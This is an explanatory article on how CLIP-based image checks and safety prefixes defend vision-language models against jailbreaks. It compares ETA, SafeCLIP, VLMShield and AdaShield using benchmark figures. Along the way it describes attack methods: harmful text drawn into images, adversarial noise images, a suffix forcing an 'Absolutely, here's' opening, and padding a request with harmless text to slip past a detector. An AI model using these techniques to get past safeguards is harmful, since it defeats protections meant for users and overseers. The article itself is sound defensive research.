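# Screening images with CLIP and adding safety prefixes to protect vision-language models

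## What are these defenses meant to stop?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input, so users can ask it about a photograph, chart or screenshot and get an answer in text. Developers usually use text to train the underlying language model to refuse harmful requests. But a model that refuses a dangerous question in plain text will often answer the same question when it comes with an image.

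One family of defenses against this problem needs no retraining. These defenses look for unsafe content in the image using CLIP, a pair of encoders (one for images, one for texts) that gives matching images and texts similar vectors. They then add a safety prefix, a short text that steers the model toward a safe answer. *ETA* ("Evaluating Then Aligning"; Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) is one such defense, and *GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later revised both of its steps.

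### How a vision-language model produces an answer

Many open vision-language models join a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, a simple example of this design. Both ETA and GuardAlign use LLaVA-1.5 as their main test model.

The vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5 is the image half of CLIP. It divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and represents each patch with an embedding, which is a list of numbers. This makes 576 embeddings per image, according to *Imp* (2024), a paper on compact models for mobile devices. The connector, a small two-layer neural network, converts each of them to the length of the language model's word embeddings. The language model is Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. It processes the 576 converted embeddings and the embeddings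 of the user's words as one sequence of tokens, the units (words or pieces of words) in which language models read and write. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), which modifies the smaller LLaVA-1.5, gives 24 layers for the encoder and 32 for the language model.

Training runs in two stages. The first uses about 558,000 image-text pairs to fit the connector's output to the language model. The second, visual instruction tuning, uses about 665,000 examples of questions and answers. It also changes the language model's weights, which hold whatever the model learned earlier about refusing.

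The model writes its answer one token at a time. If $\mathcal{E}_I$ stands for the image embeddings, $\mathcal{E}_T$ for the text embeddings and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid \mathcal{E}_I, \mathcal{E}_T) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}, \mathcal{E}_I, \mathcal{E}_T).$$

Each new token depends on the image, the request and everything the model has written so far. An answer that opens with "I cannot" is therefore likely to continue differently from one that opens with "Sure".

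Attention is the mechanism by which earlier tokens influence the current one. At each layer the model computes a query vector for the current token $i$, and a key vector and a value vector for every token $j$ up to and including it. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$, gives a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

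$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_k})}.$$

The layer then sums the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. Every layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Because the weights sum to one, giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others, and a safety prefix of a few words shares the sequence with 576 image tokens.

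### Unsafe inputs and the benchmarks that hold them

The simplest kind of unsafe input is a harmful picture with a question about it. The SPA-VL dataset (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has a test set of 265 such items, five for each of 53 categories of harm. Many of the questions are harmful as worded, regardless of what the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues collected the pictures by searching a large web collection by keyword, using CLIP to match keywords to pictures. CLIP therefore already associates these pictures with a category of harm, which could make them easier for a CLIP-based detector to catch than harmful pictures in general.

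A second kind of attack puts the harmful words in the image instead of the text prompt. FigStep shows the request as writing on a white background, and the text prompt only asks the model to supply the steps. MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 items in 13 categories and comes in several variants. ETA and GuardAlign use the variant that pairs an image generated by Stable Diffusion with a harmful phrase printed beneath it. The question in the text prompt again contains nothing explicitly harmful.

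In an adversarial noise attack, the attacker adjusts an image's pixels by numerical optimization until the image makes the model comply. The image need not depict anything. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* that images suit this attack better than text because pixel values vary continuously, so an optimizer can improve them in tiny steps, whereas an attacker using text must swap one discrete token for another. The combined image-and-text attack in ETA's tests pairs a noise image from earlier work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues with a suffix that tells the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic yes. Ding and colleagues add the same suffix to FigStep to make a harder version of it.

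The main measure on all these sets is the unsafe response rate (USR), the share of answers that a judge model labels unsafe. The judge in ETA is MD-Judge, a language model fine-tuned for this task. The table gives the rates Ding and colleagues measured without any defense for LLaVA-1.5-7B and the more recent Llama 3.2 Vision, whose developers included images in its safety training.

| Benchmark | Where the harm lies | Items | USR, LLaVA-1.5-7B | USR, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B |
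|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL Harm | picture, question or both | 265 | 46.04% | 7.17% |
| MM-SafetyBench | generated picture with a printed phrase | 1,680 | 40.46% | 19.17% |
| FigStep | text drawn in the image | 500 | 58.60% | 41.60% |
| FigStep with suffix | drawn text, plus the suffix | 500 | 62.00% | 44.00% |
| Combined attack | noise image, plus the suffix | probably 40 | 97.50% | 15.00% |

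Two of the item counts are inferred from the percentages. *ETA* lists 520 items for FigStep and 500 for the text-only benchmark AdvBench, but its unsafe rates correspond to whole numbers of answers only if the two counts are swapped. The rates for the combined attack go up in steps of 2.5 percentage points, which is consistent with 40 prompts.

Safety training with images clearly helped Llama 3.2 Vision on SPA-VL and against the noise image. It helped much less against drawn text, where the model still gave unsafe answers to about four requests in ten.

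Attack success rate (ASR) is a cruder measure that counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a fixed list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It can differ widely from USR. On SPA-VL, the undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B has a USR of 46.04% and an ASR of 72.45%, so at least a quarter of its answers contain no refusal phrase but are still judged safe. Some papers use "ASR" for a rate based on a judge model's verdicts, but here it always means the rate based on refusal phrases.

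### Why an image can draw out an answer that text would not

The attacks in FigStep and MM-SafetyBench work partly by keeping the harmful request out of the text, where the language model learned to refuse it. This can't be the full explanation, because images also raise the rate of unsafe answers to openly harmful questions.

Liu, Shang and colleagues, in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, found that even a blank image undid most of LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusals. They tested the model on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious questions, each paired with a harmless picture that the question does not need. The model gave unsafe answers in 1.91% of cases with the question alone and 5.52% when a written caption replaced the picture. The rate was 61.53% with the picture and 56.87% with a blank image.

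Ding and colleagues hypothesize that learned refusals fail on images because image embeddings fall outside the region in which the model learned to refuse. A language model has a finite vocabulary with one fixed embedding per entry, so text embeddings are discrete, and safety training used only sequences of these embeddings. Image embeddings are continuous because the connector can output any point in the space, and its outputs often lie far from every word embedding. Zhu and colleagues adopt the same explanation in *GuardAlign*.

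To test it, Ding and colleagues replaced each image embedding with the nearest word embedding, measured by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), and gave the model the resulting string of words instead of the image. On SPA-VL, the USR (the share of unsafe answers, here out of 265) fell from 46.04% to 39.25% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 40.75% to 24.91% for the 13B model. It fell by about 12 points for InternVL-Chat and 6 for InternLM-XComposer. On 100 questions from VLSafe, the drop for LLaVA-1.5-7B was larger, from 78% to 40%.

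Ding and colleagues call this direct evidence that out-of-place image embeddings are the main reason safety training fails. The drop appears in all four models and on both datasets, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the replacement both moves the input back onto word embeddings and destroys most of what the image showed. In one of their examples, a photograph of knives turns into a jumble of word fragments in which "weapons" recurs many times. A model may then give a harmless answer simply because it has less information about the picture. This objection has some force for SPA-VL, where many questions refer to the picture, but less for VLSafe, whose questions make sense without one.

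For LLaVA-1.5-7B on SPA-VL, 104 unsafe answers remained after the continuous embeddings were replaced, about 85% of the original number. This is hard to reconcile with the word "main", because if continuous embeddings caused most of the problem, removing them should have removed most of the unsafe answers. Testing random words in the image's place would help separate the possible causes, since several hundred garbled tokens are themselves unlike anything in ordinary safety training.

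An intervention by Liu and colleagues provides better evidence for the general idea. They recorded the model's internal state at the last input token, with and without an image, and found that the two sets of states formed clearly separate clusters. They then computed the shift that a meaningless image produces in the internal states and subtracted it while the model processed the real image. The unsafe rate on VLSafe fell from 61.53% to 3.15%, while accuracy on ScienceQA, a test of school science with pictures, dropped only from 68.03% to 66.14%. Because the model kept nearly all its ability to use images, a loss of image information cannot explain why it regained its refusals. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reports a related pattern in another model, Qwen2-VL, where the signs of danger in an image fail to reach the region of the model's internal space that represents unsafe concepts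 in text, and fade further from layer to layer.

The rival explanation is that training weakens safety. Visual instruction tuning changes the language model's weights, and the model may lose some of its refusals as a result. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) isolated this effect by giving the same text prompts, without images, to Vicuna-7B and the LLaVA model built from it. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 3.28% for Vicuna and 6.45% for LLaVA. On XSTest's unsafe questions, it was 9.5% for Vicuna and 26.5% for LLaVA. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues also found 247 unsafe examples in LLaVA's training data, but retraining without them lowered the XSTest rate only to 22.5%.

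In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found a much larger loss of safety. They filtered unsafe texts and images out of the training data, then trained LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a language model with strong safety training, to handle images. A safety classifier rated 10.4% of the model's answers to text-only requests as harmful before this training and 54.4% after. The model's general language ability stayed about the same, but its refusals of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous fell from 68% to 19.6%, which suggests that training on images made it more compliant in general.

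Both accounts can be true, and how much each explains seems to depend on the request. LLaVA-1.5-7B refuses almost all of the blunt questions in VLSafe when there is no image, so the damage from training must be small there, and the image causes most of the failures. With jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around refusals, Liu and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 12.73% from the text alone and 21.52% with a picture. The damage from training probably accounts for more of the failures here, although they did not test the original Vicuna on the same prompts.

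How much an input-side defense can achieve depends on why the model fails to refuse. If the model can still refuse but the image doesn't trigger a refusal, an outside detector can flag the danger and a few words of text can restore the refusal. If training has weakened the model's tendency to refuse, a safety prefix has less refusal behavior to trigger.

### Two requests, followed through the defense

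CLIP embeds the image and a sentence that names several kinds of unsafe content. If the similarity between the two embeddings, the CLIP score, reaches a threshold, the image check flags the image. The defense then adds the safety prefix, either as an instruction in the input or as opening words that the model has to continue.

In one example from *ETA*, a user attaches a picture, asks the model to imagine itself as a notorious thief, and requests ways to defeat car alarms. LLaVA-1.5-7B by itself complies and lists methods. With ETA, once the check has flagged the picture, the answer must begin with "As an AI assistant,". The model then describes advice on theft as inappropriate and offers tips for protecting a car instead. The prefix is not solely responsible for this change, because ETA also generates several candidates for each sentence and keeps the one that scores best.

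A harmless request can also include a violent picture. For example, the picture shows someone using a car as a weapon, and the user asks, "How to prevent such crimes?" The image check compares the picture with the list of unsafe content without using the question, so it may well flag this image too. A defense with only the check and the prefix would then treat this innocent user like the would-be thief. ETA first lets the model write a normal answer, then scores that answer for safety, and steps in only if both the picture and the answer look unsafe. LLaVA's answer here recommends more police, community programs and public awareness, and the user receives it unchanged.

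## How does CLIP flag an unsafe image?

The image check needs no training on examples of unsafe images, because CLIP has already learned from captioned pictures which texts fit an image.

### From matching captions to classifying images

CLIP's developers at OpenAI collected more than 400 million images with accompanying text from the web and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, as Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) recount in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*. The training is contrastive, meaning that the encoders learn to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. In a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ texts, each image has one correct text and $N-1$ wrong ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of image $i$ and text $j$, training minimizes

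$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\sigma s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\sigma s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{\sigma s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\sigma s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term is small when an image is more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. The second term makes the same comparison for a text against the images. The scale $\sigma$ is 100 in the trained model, so a text whose similarity is 0.05 higher than another's gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight.

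An ordinary image classifier learns one vector for each category and chooses the category whose vector best fits the image. CLIP's text encoder can produce such a vector from any sentence. To tell cats from dogs, a developer embeds "The image shows a cat" and "The image shows a dog" and picks the sentence more similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labeled examples of the categories.

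The loss depends only on differences between similarities. If every $s_{ij}$ rose by the same amount, both fractions would stay the same. So training teaches CLIP which of several texts fits an image best, but not how high a similarity must be for a text to count as a match. Judging an image by its similarity to a single sentence therefore requires a cutoff found by experiment.

### ETA's sentence and threshold

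ETA judges images in this second way, with one sentence and one cutoff. The CLIP score of an image $x$ and a text $t$ is

$$S(x,t) = \max\big(\cos(\mathcal{C}_I(x),\, \mathcal{C}_T(t)),\; 0\big),$$

where $\mathcal{C}_I$ and $\mathcal{C}_T$ are the image and text encoders. The sentence that Ding and colleagues use is "The image contains unsafe/porn/violent/political/physically harmful/illegal/private content." The image check flags an image if its score with this sentence is at least 0.16 and lets it pass otherwise. Setting negative values to zero makes no difference to the check, since they would fall below the threshold anyway.

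To illustrate the calculation, suppose CLIP embeddings had three numbers instead of hundreds, and the sentence had the embedding $(2, 1, 2)$, which has length 3. Suppose a photograph of a man aiming a pistol has the embedding $(6, -3, -2)$, of length 7. The dot product is $12 - 3 - 4 = 5$, so the score is $5/(3 \times 7) \approx 0.24$, and the check flags the image. If a photograph of a dog on a beach has the embedding $(2, 1, -2)$, of length 3, the dot product is $4 + 1 - 4 = 1$, so the score is $1/(3 \times 3) \approx 0.11$, and the image passes.

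The sentence covers seven kinds of content with a single embedding, so the score can't show which kind the check has found. A picture of one kind also matches only part of the sentence. Some of the words are broad, too. "Political" could fit a photograph of a candidate giving a speech, and "private" could fit a family picture.

### Where the threshold of 0.16 comes from

Ding and colleagues plotted the scores of 100 safe and 100 unsafe images, all drawn at random. The safe images came from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The unsafe ones came from MM-SafetyBench, presumably from the variant with printed phrases that ETA's tests use. Ding and colleagues found that the two groups' scores separated clearly, and set the threshold between them.

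However, the two sets differ in style as well as safety. One contains real photographs, and the other contains generated pictures with a line of text. A score that reacted only to generated images, or only to printed words, would also separate them. The clean separation may therefore partly reflect style. This is an inference, because Ding and colleagues do not report testing harmless generated pictures with harmless captions against violent photographs without text, which would settle the question.

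There is some evidence that an image's style affects CLIP's output. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared about 10,000 real and AI-generated images and found that the embeddings of the two kinds form separate groups. They also took unsafe photographs that three image classifiers, two of them built on CLIP, had caught. They used Stable Diffusion to repaint these as oil paintings at six strengths, and separately rearranged them into grids. After removing versions whose content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. The classifiers generally caught fewer images as the painting style grew stronger or the grid finer. So style alone can change a verdict, though here it hid unsafe content, while the worry about ETA's threshold is that style makes content look unsafe.

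Other results suggest that the check does more than recognize style. Ding and colleagues tried it as the only trigger for ETA's safety measures on TextVQA, a set of harmless questions about text in photographs. It wrongly flagged 4.44% of cases, if their "mis-evaluation" rate counts such flags, so printed words alone rarely trigger it. On SPA-VL's web pictures, the same setup cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 122 to 33 out of 265. The check must have flagged most of the pictures behind those 122 answers, since ETA changes an answer only when its trigger fires. However, CLIP helped select these pictures, so they are a favorable test.

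The threshold of 0.16 seems to detect some real danger, but a plot of 200 images from two very different sources probably makes the task look easier than it is. Zhu and colleagues later found that the scores of safe and unsafe images overlap in complex scenes. ETA's test on MM-SafetyBench also uses the same kind of image that helped set the threshold.

Lowering the threshold makes the check flag more images, which improves safety but interrupts more harmless requests. Ding and colleagues varied the threshold and found the same trade-off between safety and accuracy on TextVQA.

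### Earlier classifiers and a harder test

Developers used CLIP to screen images well before ETA. Stable Diffusion's safety filter, for example, is built on CLIP and covers 20 sensitive concepts. Most of the examples that Qu and colleagues list are sexual. Schramowski and colleagues built a broader classifier called Q16, named after question 16 of a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting, threatening or upsetting.

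Schramowski and colleagues first tried pairs of handwritten sentences, such as one saying that the image is about something positive and another saying it is about something negative. This worked about as well as conventional image networks trained on labeled examples, but it missed many inappropriate images. They then tuned the two sentence embeddings directly on labeled images, without changing either encoder. The best versions exceeded 90% accuracy with only 60 training images, and accuracy reached 96.3% with the full training set.

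That figure comes from a fairly easy test of Q16, because the test excluded ambiguous images. Schramowski and colleagues started with a database of 2,941 pictures that people had rated from morally bad to morally good. They kept the 962 with low ratings and the 712 with high ones, and left out the 1,267 (43%) in between.

Schramowski and colleagues ran a stricter version of Q16 on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, a standard dataset for training image classifiers, and it flagged 40,501 of them, about 3%. The flagged images most often showed gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and hundreds showed ticks and spiders. Others showed bloody scenes, swastikas and offensive writing that an earlier manual survey had missed. Schramowski and colleagues recommend that people review the flagged images and advise against removing them automatically.

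*UnsafeBench* is a harder test. Qu and colleagues searched a web collection and a gallery of AI-generated pictures using 158 keywords for unsafe content, then labeled the results by hand as unsafe (4,048 images) or safe (6,098 images). Because the safe images also came up in these searches, many of them probably resemble the unsafe ones more than a random photograph would.

Qu and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe images found. Q16 scored 0.784 on shocking images and 0.648 on violence, but only 0.483 on self-harm and 0.475 on harassment. On hateful images, it missed 30.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. These results are much worse than 96.3% accuracy would suggest, though some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels, since the annotators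 agreed only moderately.

GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, performed best overall, with an F1 score of 0.709, but it took about 50 minutes and $20 to classify 1,000 images. A CLIP check is far cheaper, which is the main reason to accept its lower accuracy in a defense that has to screen every image.

### SafeCLIP: comparing danger with a harmless alternative

*Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes both the amount of computation the check needs and the rule for flagging an image. Its method, SafeCLIP, uses a summary token called CLS, which LLaVA's vision encoder already produces alongside 576 patch embeddings to represent the whole image. LLaVA normally discards this token. SafeCLIP converts it with CLIP's original projection to make it comparable to text embeddings, then compares it with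 a stored set of descriptions.

There are five descriptions for each of eight categories: pornography, blood, guns, insulting gestures, knives, alcohol, cigarettes and neutral images. If $s_c^k$ is the similarity between the image and description $k$ of category $c$, SafeCLIP gives the category the probability

$$p(c) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{e^{100\, s_c^k}}{\sum_{c'} e^{100\, s_{c'}^k}}$$

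and flags the image if any category other than "neutral" exceeds 0.6. An unsafe description therefore has to beat a harmless one such as "Common scene photo", which is how contrastive training taught CLIP to compare texts. If only "gun" and "neutral" are serious candidates, "gun" needs a lead of about 0.004 in similarity to reach 0.6.

The rule can miss an image that fits more than one unsafe category, because the formula splits the probability between them. A picture with both a gun and blood could receive a probability of 0.5 for "gun" and 0.45 for "blood". Neither exceeds 0.6, so the image would pass even though "neutral" has a very low probability. Adding up the probabilities of all unsafe categories would avoid this.

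When SafeCLIP flags an image, it adds an instruction before the user's request that tells the model to check for harmful content and refuse if it finds any. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking LLaVA-1.5 to describe about 16,000 images from the seven unsafe categories. They compared SafeCLIP with ECSO, an earlier defense in which the model checks its own answer and, if the answer looks harmful, answers again from a caption instead of the image.

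| | SafeCLIP | ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Defense success on unsafe images | 66.9% | 52.9% |
| False positives on neutral images | 3.2% | 10.7% |
| Change in response time, neutral images | +7.2% | +24.6% |
| Change in response time, unsafe images | −5.7% | +210% |

On neutral images, which make up most ordinary use, SafeCLIP's overhead is 7.2% and ECSO's is 24.6%. In their summary, Zhao and colleagues instead compare SafeCLIP's 7.2% with ECSO's 210% overhead on unsafe images, which is not a fair comparison. On unsafe images, SafeCLIP is faster than the undefended model because refusals are short. Its check takes about a third of a millisecond.

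"Defense success" measures whether the final answer avoids the unsafe content, not whether the detector recognized the image. In a separate test, SafeCLIP put 85% of unsafe images into the right category on average, and 94.2% of neutral ones. The lower defense success rate of 66.9% suggests that the model often describes a flagged image anyway. The gap is clearest for alcohol images, where SafeCLIP classified 97.9% correctly but the defense succeeded on only 55.5%. However, a picture of someone drinking beer is a questionable example of toxic content, and describing it is arguably acceptable.

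The instruction would be of little use without the detector, which limits it to images that probably need it. When Zhao and colleagues added the instruction to every request, the model refused indiscriminately. The defense succeeded on 84.9% of unsafe images, but the model also wrongly refused 86.7% of neutral ones.

SafeCLIP's accuracy depends heavily on the wording and number of its descriptions. Average accuracy across the eight categories was 76.4% with one description per category, 86.4% with five and 81.1% with ten. For knives, it rose from 45.9% to 68.6% and then fell to 52.8%. Zhao and colleagues report these results on the same test images, so choosing five descriptions may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. This variation is also a reason to be cautious about ETA, which relies on a single sentence.

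### VLMShield: training a classifier on image and text

Like ETA's image check, SafeCLIP checks the image without using the user's request. *VLMShield* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to embed the image and the request together, and trains a small network to separate malicious inputs from benign ones.

CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens of text, and many jailbreak prompts are longer. VLMShield therefore cuts the request into overlapping chunks of up to 75 tokens and embeds each one. It then averages these into a single text embedding of 768 numbers, giving more weight to chunks that resemble the others. VLMShield joins this embedding to the 768 numbers of the image's summary token, and a three-layer network classifies the combined 1,536 numbers. If the network classifies the input as malicious, the vision-language model never receives it.

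Qi and colleagues trained VLMShield on four-fifths of a pool of 44,400 examples and held back the rest for testing. Half the pool consisted of harmless inputs from two captioning datasets, and the other half of jailbreak attacks from one collection. On new examples from the same sources, VLMShield missed at most 0.19% of attacks and raised no false alarms. On kinds of attack absent from its training data, it missed none from FigStep, 0.71% from MM-SafetyBench, 1.62% from VLSafe and 2.13% from HADES, which hides harmful content in altered images. It took 0.34 seconds per input, or about 4% of the total time for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

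These low error rates raise the same question as ETA's threshold. If all the harmless examples come from captioning datasets and all the attacks from a jailbreak collection, a network can succeed by learning which dataset an input belongs to. Qi and colleagues plotted the embeddings of different datasets and found that attacks of the same type lay close together even when they came from different sources. The plots are suggestive, but the false alarm rates on unfamiliar harmless inputs are better evidence. VLMShield wrongly flagged only 0.16% of inputs from MMBench and 3.67% from MM-Vet, two general tests of vision-language models, so it has learned more than how to recognize a captioning request.

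It is unclear how well VLMShield handles requests that merely sound dangerous, such as the question about preventing crime that accompanied a violent picture in ETA's example, because none of the four harmless datasets is designed to contain them. VLMShield can at least use the wording of such a question. When Qi and colleagues plotted the image embeddings alone, harmless and malicious inputs overlapped heavily. This doesn't show that CLIP is bad at finding unsafe pictures, because many of the attacks put the harm in the text. It shows only that checking the image is insufficient against attacks in general.

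Qi and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the detector works. One attack buried the malicious request in up to 100 times as much harmless text, so that it would count for little in the weighted average. At 100 times, 8.73% of these inputs passed the detector. But the extra text confused the vision-language model, and only 3.82% both passed and led it to produce harmful content. The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 1.41% for such attacks, which does not match these results.

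### How often is a flag correct?

A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false flags if unsafe images are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images, of which 1% are unsafe, and uses SafeCLIP. As a simplification, treat its defense success rate of 66.9% as the share of unsafe images it detects. It then flags 669 of the 1,000 unsafe images and misses 331. It also wrongly flags 3.2% of the 99,000 harmless images, which is 3,168. The share of flags that are correct is

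$$\frac{669}{669 + 3{,}168} \approx 17\%.$$

About five out of six flags would therefore fall on harmless images. The result depends strongly on how common unsafe images are:

| Unsafe images among 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 67 | 3,197 | 2% |
| 1% | 669 | 3,168 | 17% |
| 10% | 6,690 | 2,880 | 70% |
| 50% | 33,450 | 1,600 | 95% |

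The last row is for a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe images, like the one used to set ETA's threshold. A detector that does very well on such a test can still be wrong about most of the images it flags in ordinary use.

Better detection alone would not raise the share of correct flags much. If the detector caught all 1,000 unsafe images in the 1% case and still wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others, only 24% of its flags would be correct. The false positive rate matters more, and it varies with the kind of harmless image. With VLMShield's false positive rate on MM-Vet, about 21% of flags would be correct, compared with about 86% with its rate on MMBench. ETA's image check had a false positive rate of 4.44% on TextVQA, and at that rate at most 19% of its flags would be correct. This is one reason ETA also checks the model's answer before it intervenes.

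## How does a safety prefix change the response?

After flagging an image, a defense can add two kinds of safety prefix. A prompt prefix is an instruction in the model's input, for example to refuse if the picture shows something dangerous. A response prefill is the first words of the answer, which the defense chooses in advance and the model has to continue.

### Instructions and fixed openings

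Prompt prefixes and response prefills are easy to confuse because papers describe both as "prepending" text, and because the same words can serve as either. ETA uses "As an AI assistant," as a response prefill, placing it at the start of the answer and letting the model write the rest. GuardAlign credits ETA with this phrase but describes it as an addition to the prompt, and its formulas treat it as one. The formulas strengthen attention from the tokens of the user's request to the tokens of the prefix. Since tokens can't attend to later ones, the prefix has to come before the request.

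A prefix can influence only what comes after it. A prompt prefix placed before the request can affect both how the model processes the request and every token of the answer. A prefill comes after the image and the request, so it can affect only the rest of the answer. However, the model has to continue from a prefill because it is already the start of the answer, while it can ignore an instruction in the prompt.

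The techniques also need different access to the model. Ye and colleagues call access "black-box" if someone can only send inputs and observe outputs, and "white-box" if they also have the model's parameters, architecture and gradients. A prompt prefix needs only black-box access, so a company can use it with a model hosted by another company. A prefill doesn't need parameters or gradients either, but the defender must be able to start the answer and have the model continue it. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, but users of a hosted model can do it only if the provider accepts partly written answers.

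### How an opening affects the words after it

A prefill shortens the product that gives an answer's probability. Suppose a defense fixes the first $k$ tokens as $f_1, \dots, f_k$. The probability of the rest of the answer is then

$$P(y_{k+1},\dots,y_L \mid \mathcal{E}_I, \mathcal{E}_T, f_1,\dots,f_k) = \prod_{i=k+1}^{L} P(y_i \mid f_1,\dots,f_k,\, y_{k+1},\dots,y_{i-1},\, \mathcal{E}_I, \mathcal{E}_T).$$

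The product now starts at token $k+1$, so it no longer matters how unlikely the model was to choose the opening words itself. But every later factor is still conditioned on the fixed tokens, so they can change the probability of every later token.

For example, suppose a model has only two ways to open its answer to a harmful request. It chooses "Sure," 90% of the time and "As an AI assistant," 10% of the time. After "Sure," it gives harmful content in 95% of cases. After "As an AI assistant," it complies in 20% of cases and refuses in 80%, but one in eight of these refusals later gives way to harmful content. The probability of harm after this opening is therefore

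$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.125 = 0.30.$$

Without a defense, the overall probability of harm is $0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.885$. Prefilling the response with "As an AI assistant," lowers it to 0.30. A third of the remaining harm comes from late reversals, in which the answer starts with a refusal but then gives the harmful content.

A prompt prefix changes how likely the model is to produce each opening, without fixing which one it produces. If an instruction raised the chance of the safer opening from 10% to 60% and changed nothing else, the probability of harm would be $0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.30 = 0.56$. A real instruction would also affect the later tokens, because it stays in the input while the model writes.

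The example also shows the limits of a prefill. A prefill doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only make the model continue as it already would after those words. The model may almost never choose that opening for the request at hand. If so, the safety of answers it starts that way on its own is a poor predictor of how safe the prefilled answer will be, because the model probably chooses that opening mostly for requests it was already inclined to refuse.

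Attackers exploit the same dependence on the opening. Ding and colleagues added their suffix, which asks for an answer that begins "Absolutely, here's", to the text-only questions of AdvBench. The USR rose from 10.77% to 98.85% for the undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 1.92% to 96.92% for the 13B model. Asking for a different opening thus removed nearly all of the models' refusals. A prefill should defend well against this attack because the response then can't begin with the opening that the attacker asks for.

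### AdaShield's fixed prompt

*AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a prompt prefix to defend against attacks that put the harmful request in the image, such as FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. The simpler version, AdaShield-S, puts the same prompt before every request. The model receives the unchanged image and $P \oplus Q$, the prompt $P$ followed by the user's request $Q$ (notation from *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety*, 2025).

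The prompt tells the model to examine the image for text or objects that suggest harmful, illegal or dangerous activity, then consider the image and the request together. If the content is unethical, illegal or dangerous, the model should answer "I am sorry". The last sentence tells it to carry out the request "safely and correctly" instead, which presumably applies only to requests that pass the inspection.

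Wang and colleagues used attack success rate (ASR) to test which parts of the prompt matter. In one variant, they replaced the instruction to say "I am sorry" with a general instruction not to engage. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the ASR rose from 24.43% to 64.61% on MM-SafetyBench and from 26.05% to 62.09% on FigStep. They conclude that the prompt has to specify how the model should refuse. But "I am sorry" is one of the phrases used to identify refusals when calculating ASR. A refusal worded differently could count as a successful attack, so part of the increase may come from how ASR is measured.

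A longer prompt was not always better, and a wording that worked well on one model could work poorly on another. One variant kept the step that inspects the image but dropped the step that considers the image and request together. With LLaVA, this variant reduced the ASR on FigStep to 0.23%, compared with 26.05% for the full prompt. With CogVLM, another vision-language model, the variant had an ASR of 24.42%, and the full prompt had 0%.

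### Refining and retrieving prompts

One general prompt worked poorly for subjects such as legal, financial and health advice, so Wang and colleagues built a second version, AdaShield-A, with a collection of more specific prompts. They start with a small number of malicious requests. If the target model gives a harmful answer to one of them, a second language model uses the failed prompt and the answer to write a new prompt. This repeats until the target model refuses. Wang and colleagues then test the new prompt on other malicious requests and discard it if it generalizes poorly. They have GPT-4 reword the successful prompts for variety and store each one with the request that produced it.

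AdaShield-A embeds the text and image of a user's request with CLIP and joins the two embeddings into one. It then finds the most similar stored request. If the cosine similarity is above 0.7, it gives the model the prompt stored with that request. Otherwise it treats the user's request as harmless and adds nothing.

The table gives the ASR that Wang and colleagues measured in 2024.

| Model | Attack | No defense | AdaShield-S | AdaShield-A |
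|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | MM-SafetyBench | 75.75% | 24.43% | 15.22% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | FigStep | 70.47% | 26.05% | 10.47% |
| CogVLM | MM-SafetyBench | 83.62% | 16.07% | 1.37% |
| CogVLM | FigStep | 85.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MiniGPT-v2-13B | MM-SafetyBench | 65.75% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MiniGPT-v2-13B | FigStep | 95.71% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

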